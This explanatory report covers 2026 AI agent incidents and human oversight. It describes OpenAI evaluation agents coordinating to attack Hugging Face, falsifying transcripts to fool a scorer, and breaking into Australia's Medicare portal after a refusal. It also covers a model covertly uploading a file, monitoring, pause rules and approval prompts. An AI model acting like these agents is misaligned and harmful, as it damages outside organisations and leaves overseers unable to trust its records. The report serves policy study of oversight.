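If staff had received a severe page at 12:03 on 19 July, the rule would have required them to pause the activity by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, the 12:03 alert came from a network security tool rather than a chain-of-thought monitor. Responders only later traced it to ExploitGym, and until then they could not have known which run to pause. OpenAI is therefore building tools to find and halt evaluations by the type of task, agent or workload.

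Agents can still do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server three minutes after uploading the file that made the theft possible. No human response would have prevented that theft, but a pause within an hour could have prevented most of the spread over the next day. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if staff do not answer a page quickly. Eventually, it wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

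False alarms will make the rule harder to follow. The July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 2,000, staff will receive ten false alarms and have to clear each within half an hour or pause the work. If this happens every week as a release date approaches, they will be tempted to accept weaker evidence that an alarm is false. The rule depends on OpenAI still requiring them to show this "conclusively".

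OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the same class as Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. This closes the gap that left the ExploitGym runs unmonitored.

The company is also adding rules for misbehaving agents to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The rules will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must take part. They will also specify who may pause the work, who notifies outside victims and who approves a restart. If such rules had existed earlier, the team that saw the message board in May would have known whom to tell, and someone would have had to take responsibility for the restart in July.

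Much of this was unfinished when OpenAI described it in August. The company was still developing the escalation triggers and shutdown tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The two time limits are goals, and OpenAI has not published how often staff meet them.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure from outsiders in late July for more than OpenAI's own account. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 29 July it agreed to let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on its premises over three visits, the last ending on 16 August.

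They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some agents handed out work to others or persuaded them to risk failing their own exercise so that the group could learn something.

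METR also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had described them as looking for solutions to their exercises. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden texts, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Agents attacked another company to get round this expected check, which OpenAI's scorer did not make. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their reason for attacking.

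The evidence has serious weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and most had small gaps. At least 96, around 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done, because agents had been experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators noticed only falsifications that were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

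Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the analysing agent did not make the deception clear. METR admits that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the agents doing its analysis. The estimated size of the incident is probably about right, because the message count comes from the message board itself. Claims about why the attacking agents acted as they did deserve more caution, because they depend more on interpretation.

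### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. It let them quote at most 30 passages from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It discloses that it relies on good relations with AI companies, and that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing choices. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it.

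OpenAI met only part of the standard for such investigations that METR had published in late July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises that standard.

| What METR thinks investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
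| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had a reasonable explanation for the first restriction. It had cut off access to the research model after the incident, and says that its own researchers could not use it either. METR also estimated that a full investigation could take months, which would have left the public waiting much longer for basic facts.

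The access did produce findings that OpenAI had little commercial reason to want published, such as the number of agents that joined the attack while recognising that it was wrong. It also improved over time. For the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned whether the data were complete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Investigators who depend entirely on OpenAI's goodwill could not have forced it to provide more transcripts, but these investigators did at least test what they received.

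OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two may be describing different records. METR could not ask OpenAI about this because it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The difference matters because a monitor that reads a false record of an agent's actions may misjudge them.

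The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It cannot support OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, because its agreed scope excluded the events in May and OpenAI's own inquiry, safeguards and planned remedies. OpenAI is the only source for what staff knew on 27 June and why they let the run continue. Law enforcement may find out more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and that attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

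## The Australian Medicare portal: telling the people affected

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had found the break-in by 12 August, during the review of past agent activity that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by writing to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

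The damage was slight, but the case is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. The Australian Computer Society's publication Information Age has arranged them into a timeline.

### What the agent did

As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. When the portal denied it access to some information, the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

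OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It later told Information Age that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

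The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was a little more cautious. He said that "at this stage" the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, and that there was no evidence of a wider breach of the agency's network (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). These assurances are credible because the portal held only general figures, such as spending.

The agent also visited three other government websites. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described its behaviour there as "entirely normal" and said it had seen only public information. The documents released later are hard to reconcile with his claim that the behaviour was normal, because one of the three sites was the Institute's.

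### When each party found out

| Date in Australia (2026) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
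| 17 September | Staff brief advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, who asks for an urgent meeting | 90 |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office tells the prime minister's office and other ministers' offices | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

SBS News published *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) just after 7 am on 24 September in eastern Australia, when it was still 23 September in New York, where Albanese was speaking.

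The email was sent 83 days after the break-in and 29 days after 12 August. The documents show that OpenAI had a record of the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, so OpenAI had that record for at least 29 days before the email.

A law that requires notice within, say, five days has to define when the five days begin. If they began at the break-in, OpenAI's deadline would have been 24 June, before it knew anything had happened. If they began at discovery, the deadline would have been 17 August at the latest. If they began only when OpenAI had confirmed the facts, the company could have extended its own deadline by continuing to investigate. Counting separately from the time of notification would measure how quickly the recipient acts. Services Australia told the Signals Directorate more than five and a half days after the email arrived.

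A deadline that runs from discovery is the fairest to the developer. A European code described in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* sets its deadline from the moment a provider becomes aware. But lawmakers would have to decide whether a company becomes aware when software raises an alert, when an employee suspects something or when the security team records it. A company that never looks for break-ins would also never trigger the deadline. OpenAI found this break-in by searching the records of billions of evaluation and training runs.

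A deadline for notices would also not have affected the first 54 days, which only better monitoring could have shortened. In another incident, which OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The Medicare agent tried another route after a refusal, and The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* quotes Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, who thinks monitors should look for agents that do this.

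### OpenAI's explanation for the delay

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary because the company had to work out what had happened at each of the many websites its agents had visited. It eventually alerted dozens of institutions around the world.

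OpenAI could not test the flaw in the Medicare server without breaking in again. Only Services Australia could finish that check, and its staff did so four days after seeing the email, with a weekend in between. OpenAI could have sent its findings as provisional in mid-August. It had been much quicker in July, when it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found evidence linking its agents to that attack.

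Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" and that an email to a public mailbox was an unacceptable way to tell a government. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said companies must report incidents promptly, completely and to the right place, and that OpenAI's report did not meet these requirements. Sam Altman admitted to Albanese that OpenAI had not done enough, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*.

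OpenAI's choice of mailbox probably affected Services Australia's response. Members of the public use that mailbox to report vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could exploit, whereas an incident notice is more urgent because someone has already exploited the flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other organisations' software, but nobody has established that its staff sent the Medicare email under that policy. The email described the agent's intrusion but presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". Services Australia first checked whether the flaw was real, and its security chief, Garrett McDonald, told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability".

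### Delays inside the government

Almost 36 hours passed before agency staff saw the email in their daily check of the inbox. They started to validate the flaw after the weekend, confirmed it, and rated its impact as low. That rating was reasonable given what the AI agent had taken, but it did not reflect that the agent had broken into a government server on its own initiative.

Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body with the most obvious interest in a misbehaving agent, heard nothing until 19 September. That day, one of Gallagher's staff asked whether the agency had involved the institute, and suggested doing so soon "as we will get asked when they were advised". McDonald replied that his team had focused on verifying the flaw, limiting the damage and searching for further intrusions. Those were the right priorities, but the team also had time to phone the institute.

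The account also changed slightly by the time it reached Gallagher. An official briefing for her on 18 September said there was no evidence of access to "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data". OpenAI had denied access to the first three but had said that the agent read internal program files and settings.

By then Gallagher's staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the break-in first. McDonald planned to ask the company not to publish anything about it unless both sides agreed. The government told the public nine days after the portal went offline. Publicity could no longer have helped anyone attack the portal, although investigators were still checking other systems. OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least 29 days before it told the government, which took another 14 days to tell the public.

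### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Gallagher's staff were worried because OpenAI had just begun to publish such cases. On 16 September, six days after the email, the company released a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports. The framework defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

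Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate it and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, including those where the company may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable.

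OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare break-in almost certainly would have too, since it also affected another organisation. OpenAI has therefore set deadlines for simpler cases but not for those in which outsiders may need to protect themselves.

For simpler cases, the targets would be a large improvement. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered the behaviour in its first reports. OpenAI found one case 38 days before publication (9 August), another 69 days before (9 July), and several 114 days before (25 May).

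The framework is most useful for near misses. In one of the six reports, a model was asked to list large lakes. It worked out the answer with code, then uploaded a file to the internet without telling the user, so that it could cite the file as a source. Nobody was harmed, so a law that covers only harmful incidents would not require a report. The Next Web identifies the same gap in the European code. OpenAI is also willing to publish cases before it has fixed the behaviour, so other developers can look for the same problem.

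But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and warns that the reports do not indicate how often misalignment occurs. Readers can't tell whether the six cases were the only serious ones or a small selection. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

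### The Rapid Review and the proposed law

The Australian government ordered a review of the incident and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Under several recommendations, officials would only consider or explore an idea, so the government can accept them without committing to a particular law. Officials would consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. They would also explore legal protection for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Another option is a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a model did harm and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps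 to prevent that harm.

The review also dealt with the government's own weaknesses. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which repackages other outlets' reporting, mentions clearer rules on when agencies must pass on a warning. Agencies would also shut down or isolate systems that do not need to be online.

On the same day, ministers proposed six duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. The companies would have to:

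- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly"
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- follow updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". None of this is law yet, and ministers plan to introduce legislation in 2027. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government published no draft bill or start date, and did not specify which companies the duties would cover, what counts as an incident or what "rapidly" means.

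Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to disclose them. OpenAI is unlikely to face charges over the Medicare break-in. The federal police received no formal report of a crime and did not open an investigation.

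### What a notice should contain

OpenAI's email included some of what a good notice needs. It explained roughly how the agent got in, listed what it had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's difficulties suggest what else a sender should include or make clearer.

| Contents of the notice | What happened in the Medicare case |
|---|---|
| A subject line stating that an intrusion has taken place | Staff handled the email as a report of a possible flaw |
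| Exact times, network addresses and the method of entry | Staff searched their logs to check that the agent had done nothing more |
| What the agent read, wrote or changed, and what the sender does not yet know | The minister's briefing ruled out more than OpenAI had |
| What the recipient should do immediately | The portal stayed online for more than five days after the email |
| A contact who can answer questions the same day | On 17 September, officials arranged a call with OpenAI's security team for five days later |
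| Plans for publication and the date of the next update | The minister's staff did not know whether OpenAI would announce the break-in first |

The sender should also confirm that someone has read the notice. If an agency has no suitable contact, the sender can go to the national cybersecurity authority, in this case the Signals Directorate.

### Speed, secrecy and candour

A company can balance speed and accuracy by sending its notice in stages. The first message would list what the company's records show and what it has yet to check, and later messages would correct the first. A wrong first message would make the recipient spend some hours searching its logs, but a late one would leave the flaw open for longer. The Medicare portal was online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the break-in. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, estimates that attackers now exploit a newly found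 flaw in about ten hours, down from two and a half years, according to Head Topics. Agencies may start to ignore provisional notices if they get too many, so each notice should include an estimate of how likely an intrusion is.

Temporary secrecy is justified, because others could have copied the agent's method if OpenAI had published it in August. A public announcement can therefore wait until the flaw is closed, but the affected organisation should get a private email right away.

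Encouraging companies to report honestly while still holding them responsible is harder. A parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited-use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. The case for them is that companies have a reason to search less if they expect punishment for whatever they find, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its own records. The proposed "failure to prevent" offence could strengthen that reason, since a frank report might become the main evidence in a prosecution.

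However, a broad protection could let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting what it had done. A narrower rule would protect the contents of a prompt report but still let prosecutors use other evidence, such as the victim's server logs. Under that rule, a company that waited 29 days to report might lose the protection. Ministers did not mention limited-use protections when they announced the proposed duties, although the review's recommendation to explore something similar still stands.

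The argument for protection is strongest for near misses, because there is no victim to compensate and often nobody outside the company could discover what happened. The agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare was a near miss. If OpenAI had detected it and stopped the run, the agent would never have reached the Medicare portal.

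## Human approval of AI decisions and actions

Companies can try to prevent an intrusion like the one in Australia by making an agent ask a person for approval before it acts. Similarly, in hiring, lending and medicine, a professional makes the final decision on what an AI system recommends. But that person can still miss a mistake. Human oversight takes three main forms, which fail in different ways.

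| Form of oversight | What the person does | Where it works best | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Says yes or no before anything happens | Rare actions that are hard to reverse | So many requests arrive that the person stops reading them |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | Watches the work and stops it if it goes wrong | Long tasks with steps that someone can undo | The harm happens before the person notices |
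| Review afterwards | Checks finished decisions, or a sample of them | Decisions that the organisation can still correct | The person affected has already lost the job or the loan |

Supervision can also fail after an alarm, as it did on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking evaluation did not need to stop.

### Hiring and lending with AI advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they would correct a biased system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

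The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" adviser used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" adviser did not use gender or nationality.

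Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more money. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had the fair adviser and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told those with an adviser how it worked, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

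The professionals were as likely to follow the generic adviser as the fair one, so the warning made no measurable difference. Even when the adviser rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The advice still affected who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair adviser, but German professionals' bias against Italians did not. The generic adviser shifted choices towards men and away from Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the experiment, reports that the generic adviser produced discrimination against women overall, but the detailed results in the full report show this mainly among male professionals.

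Gaudeul and colleagues call the professionals' behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. This reluctance helps oversight only if people reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two applicants in 90 cases out of 100, and a manager overrides it in 45 cases without being able to tell which picks are wrong. The manager will correct four or five mistakes and spoil about 40 good choices, so the number of right decisions falls from 90 to about 54.

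Something similar may have happened in the experiment. Bankers with the generic adviser got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, and would have got 120 if they had always followed its advice. The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers trained the advisers on the same pool of applicants and kept no separate test set.

The task was also artificial, because these professionals saw only six facts about a stranger. A recruiter who has met a candidate may know something that the software does not. Thirteen of the professionals later gave interviews. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

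People sometimes follow biased advice much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which participants chose candidates equally across racial groups when they worked alone, but picked those favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, how strongly people tend to follow AI advice appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether they have to answer for the result. A company therefore cannot assume its staff will behave like the participants in either study.

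### When people accept wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on the two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A doctor who overlooks a sick patient because the sepsis alarm did not go off makes an error of omission.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions both alone and with help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's advice 64.6% of the time, but gave up the correct answer in about a third of these cases.

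Citations made the physicians easier to persuade. They resisted 92% of the wrong advice without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the wrong advice with one. They also accepted 77% of the correct advice when it had a citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. The study sorted the model's answers by whether they had a supporting citation and did not add citations at random, so other differences between the answers may account for part of the effect.

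The gain in accuracy shows that the model helped the doctors, but finding out whether the doctors improved on the model requires comparing doctors who use the model with the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes trials that made this comparison. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. A 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues had a similar result for decisions about patient care, and the doctors who used GPT-4 took longer. These trials give little support to the idea that adding a doctor automatically makes an AI's answer safer. However, they used written cases, and in a hospital the doctor can also examine the patient.

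Explanations are a weak remedy for over-reliance. In another randomised study that *AI Consilium* describes, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not prevent this. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's also helps, although it takes up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

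### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Many users had also turned off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly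 anything.

A reviewer who approves 97% of commands may be careful or careless. Suppose that 10 commands in 1,000 are dangerous and another 20 are harmless but unwanted. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve the other 97%. Someone who rejected 30 commands at random would have the same approval rate, but would probably catch none of the dangerous ones.

When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. This shows that many users read the plans, but it does not measure how well they notice danger, since they may reject a plan because they dislike the design.

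Anthropic measured vigilance directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who were not told the study's purpose. Partway through each session, it put a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each risky action may go ahead. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to argue for approval. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers had caught six of the 116 it let through.

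The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers do, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let Claude work for longer without interruption. But the drop from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session.

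Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

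In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

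As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to supervising the work. In the February data, people with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures suggest that experienced users are paying attention, but don't show whether they would stop a dangerous command in time.

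Anthropic argues from these findings that lawmakers should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. The planted-command study supports that view for routine commands, but it does not support removing approval for the few actions that could do serious damage. A person who sees one such request a day is in a very different position from someone clicking through their sixtieth prompt in an afternoon.

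### One reviewer and 1,000 requests a day

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 daily requests needs just over five and a half hours, which fits into a working day. But 20 seconds is only enough to read a short command, not to find out which files it would delete or who else needs them. If a proper check takes three minutes, the same requests need 50 hours of work a day, or about seven full-time reviewers.

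Now suppose that ten of the requests are dangerous and that the reviewer performs like Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. The reviewer gets through the first 50 in 17 minutes. Over the whole day, the expected number of dangerous requests caught is

10 × (0.05 × 0.17 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.56.

The reviewer therefore approves more than nine dangerous requests a day and stops about one every two days. This is a rough extrapolation because Anthropic did not test anyone for a whole day, but a reviewer is unlikely to become more alert as the day goes on.

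An automatic filter would make the reviewer's job manageable. Anthropic's earlier classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, the filter would stop about eight of the ten dangerous requests and about four harmless ones. The reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each of these 12 requests and finish in three hours.

About two dangerous requests would still get through. The reviewer could use the rest of the day to check a random sample of the 988 requests that the filter allowed, but a sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including either one. Such samples are mainly useful for estimating, over several weeks, how often the filter misses dangerous requests.

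### Conditions for effective oversight

Human review can become a formality if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, as Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. Their paper is a perspective without new data, but the experiments support much of it and suggest that effective review also depends on other conditions.

Reviewers need information that lets them check a request. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning out-of-date versions of a project's code. Claude tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If an approval prompt shows the command but not where the files are, the reviewer can't tell which copies would be deleted. More text does not always help, though, as the physicians' response to citations shows.

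Reviewers must also be able to judge the work and know the system's usual mistakes. Judging the work is easier in software than in many other fields because a developer can run the code and see whether it works, whereas checking a legal opinion may take as much expertise as writing one.

Even a reviewer with enough time and skill needs the authority to reject an AI's decision. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their organisations' guidelines. A bank that wants its loan officers to override biased scores should tell them so, and should not penalise them for the extra time this takes.

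A person who rejects an AI's decision or action must also have another way to get the work done. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route, so a mistaken refusal does little harm. A loan officer who rejects an AI's score may have to assess the whole application by hand while the queue grows. If the employer makes no allowance for the extra work, accepting the score will usually be easier.

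Finally, reviewers need to learn when they were wrong. Few lenders find out whether an applicant they rejected would have repaid the loan, so experience alone may not improve their judgement. An employer can plant known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did, then tell reviewers which ones they missed. This would also show the employer how well its oversight works, which an approval rate cannot do.

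Kasneci and Kasneci suggest matching the form of control to the risk. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need confirmation from a person who sees the evidence, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. There may be few enough serious cases for this to work. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, although Claude classified the actions and could not always tell real ones from tests. At that rate, eight of the 1,000 daily requests would need close attention.

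### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for "high-risk" systems take effect on later dates. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about personal credit. The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

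Article 14 deals with design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to put in place. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
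- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, for example, the seller must ensure that a loan officer can override a score, and the bank must choose an officer who knows how to do so and is allowed to.

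These articles cover most of the conditions for effective oversight, but they do not set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. They also generally do not require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. A general coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 would not govern whether Claude Code has to ask before it runs a command.

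The experiments cast most doubt on the duty on automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's warning about the generic adviser had no measurable effect, so a provider may meet the wording of the duty by adding an on-screen warning without changing what users do. Gaudeul and colleagues argue that regulators still need to turn Article 14's principles into practical standards.

### Ben Green's objection and the replies

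In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that such rules can do harm. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official may have had only 20 seconds to look at the case, but the agency and the seller can blame them if something goes wrong.

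Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to adopt an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that Green undervalues what people can do. The physicians resisted nearly two-thirds of the wrong advice when they had known the right answer, which is a useful though unreliable check. Green can accept this, since he asks for evidence that oversight works in a particular setting. A welfare office, for example, could not learn much about its own staff from the evidence on physicians.

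Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness under the AI Act, notes that legal scholars often connect oversight with human autonomy, the right of people to determine their own lives. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person who can respond to it. This is a good reason to keep a human in the process, but a weak one if the official has no time to listen, because then the applicant only appears to get a hearing.

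Defenders of the Act can also point out that it does not rely on human oversight alone. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and try to correct it, so a provider cannot lawfully leave the whole problem to the loan officer. This is probably the best answer to the charge that the Act legitimises flawed systems, but it depends on regulators also enforcing the duties beyond oversight.

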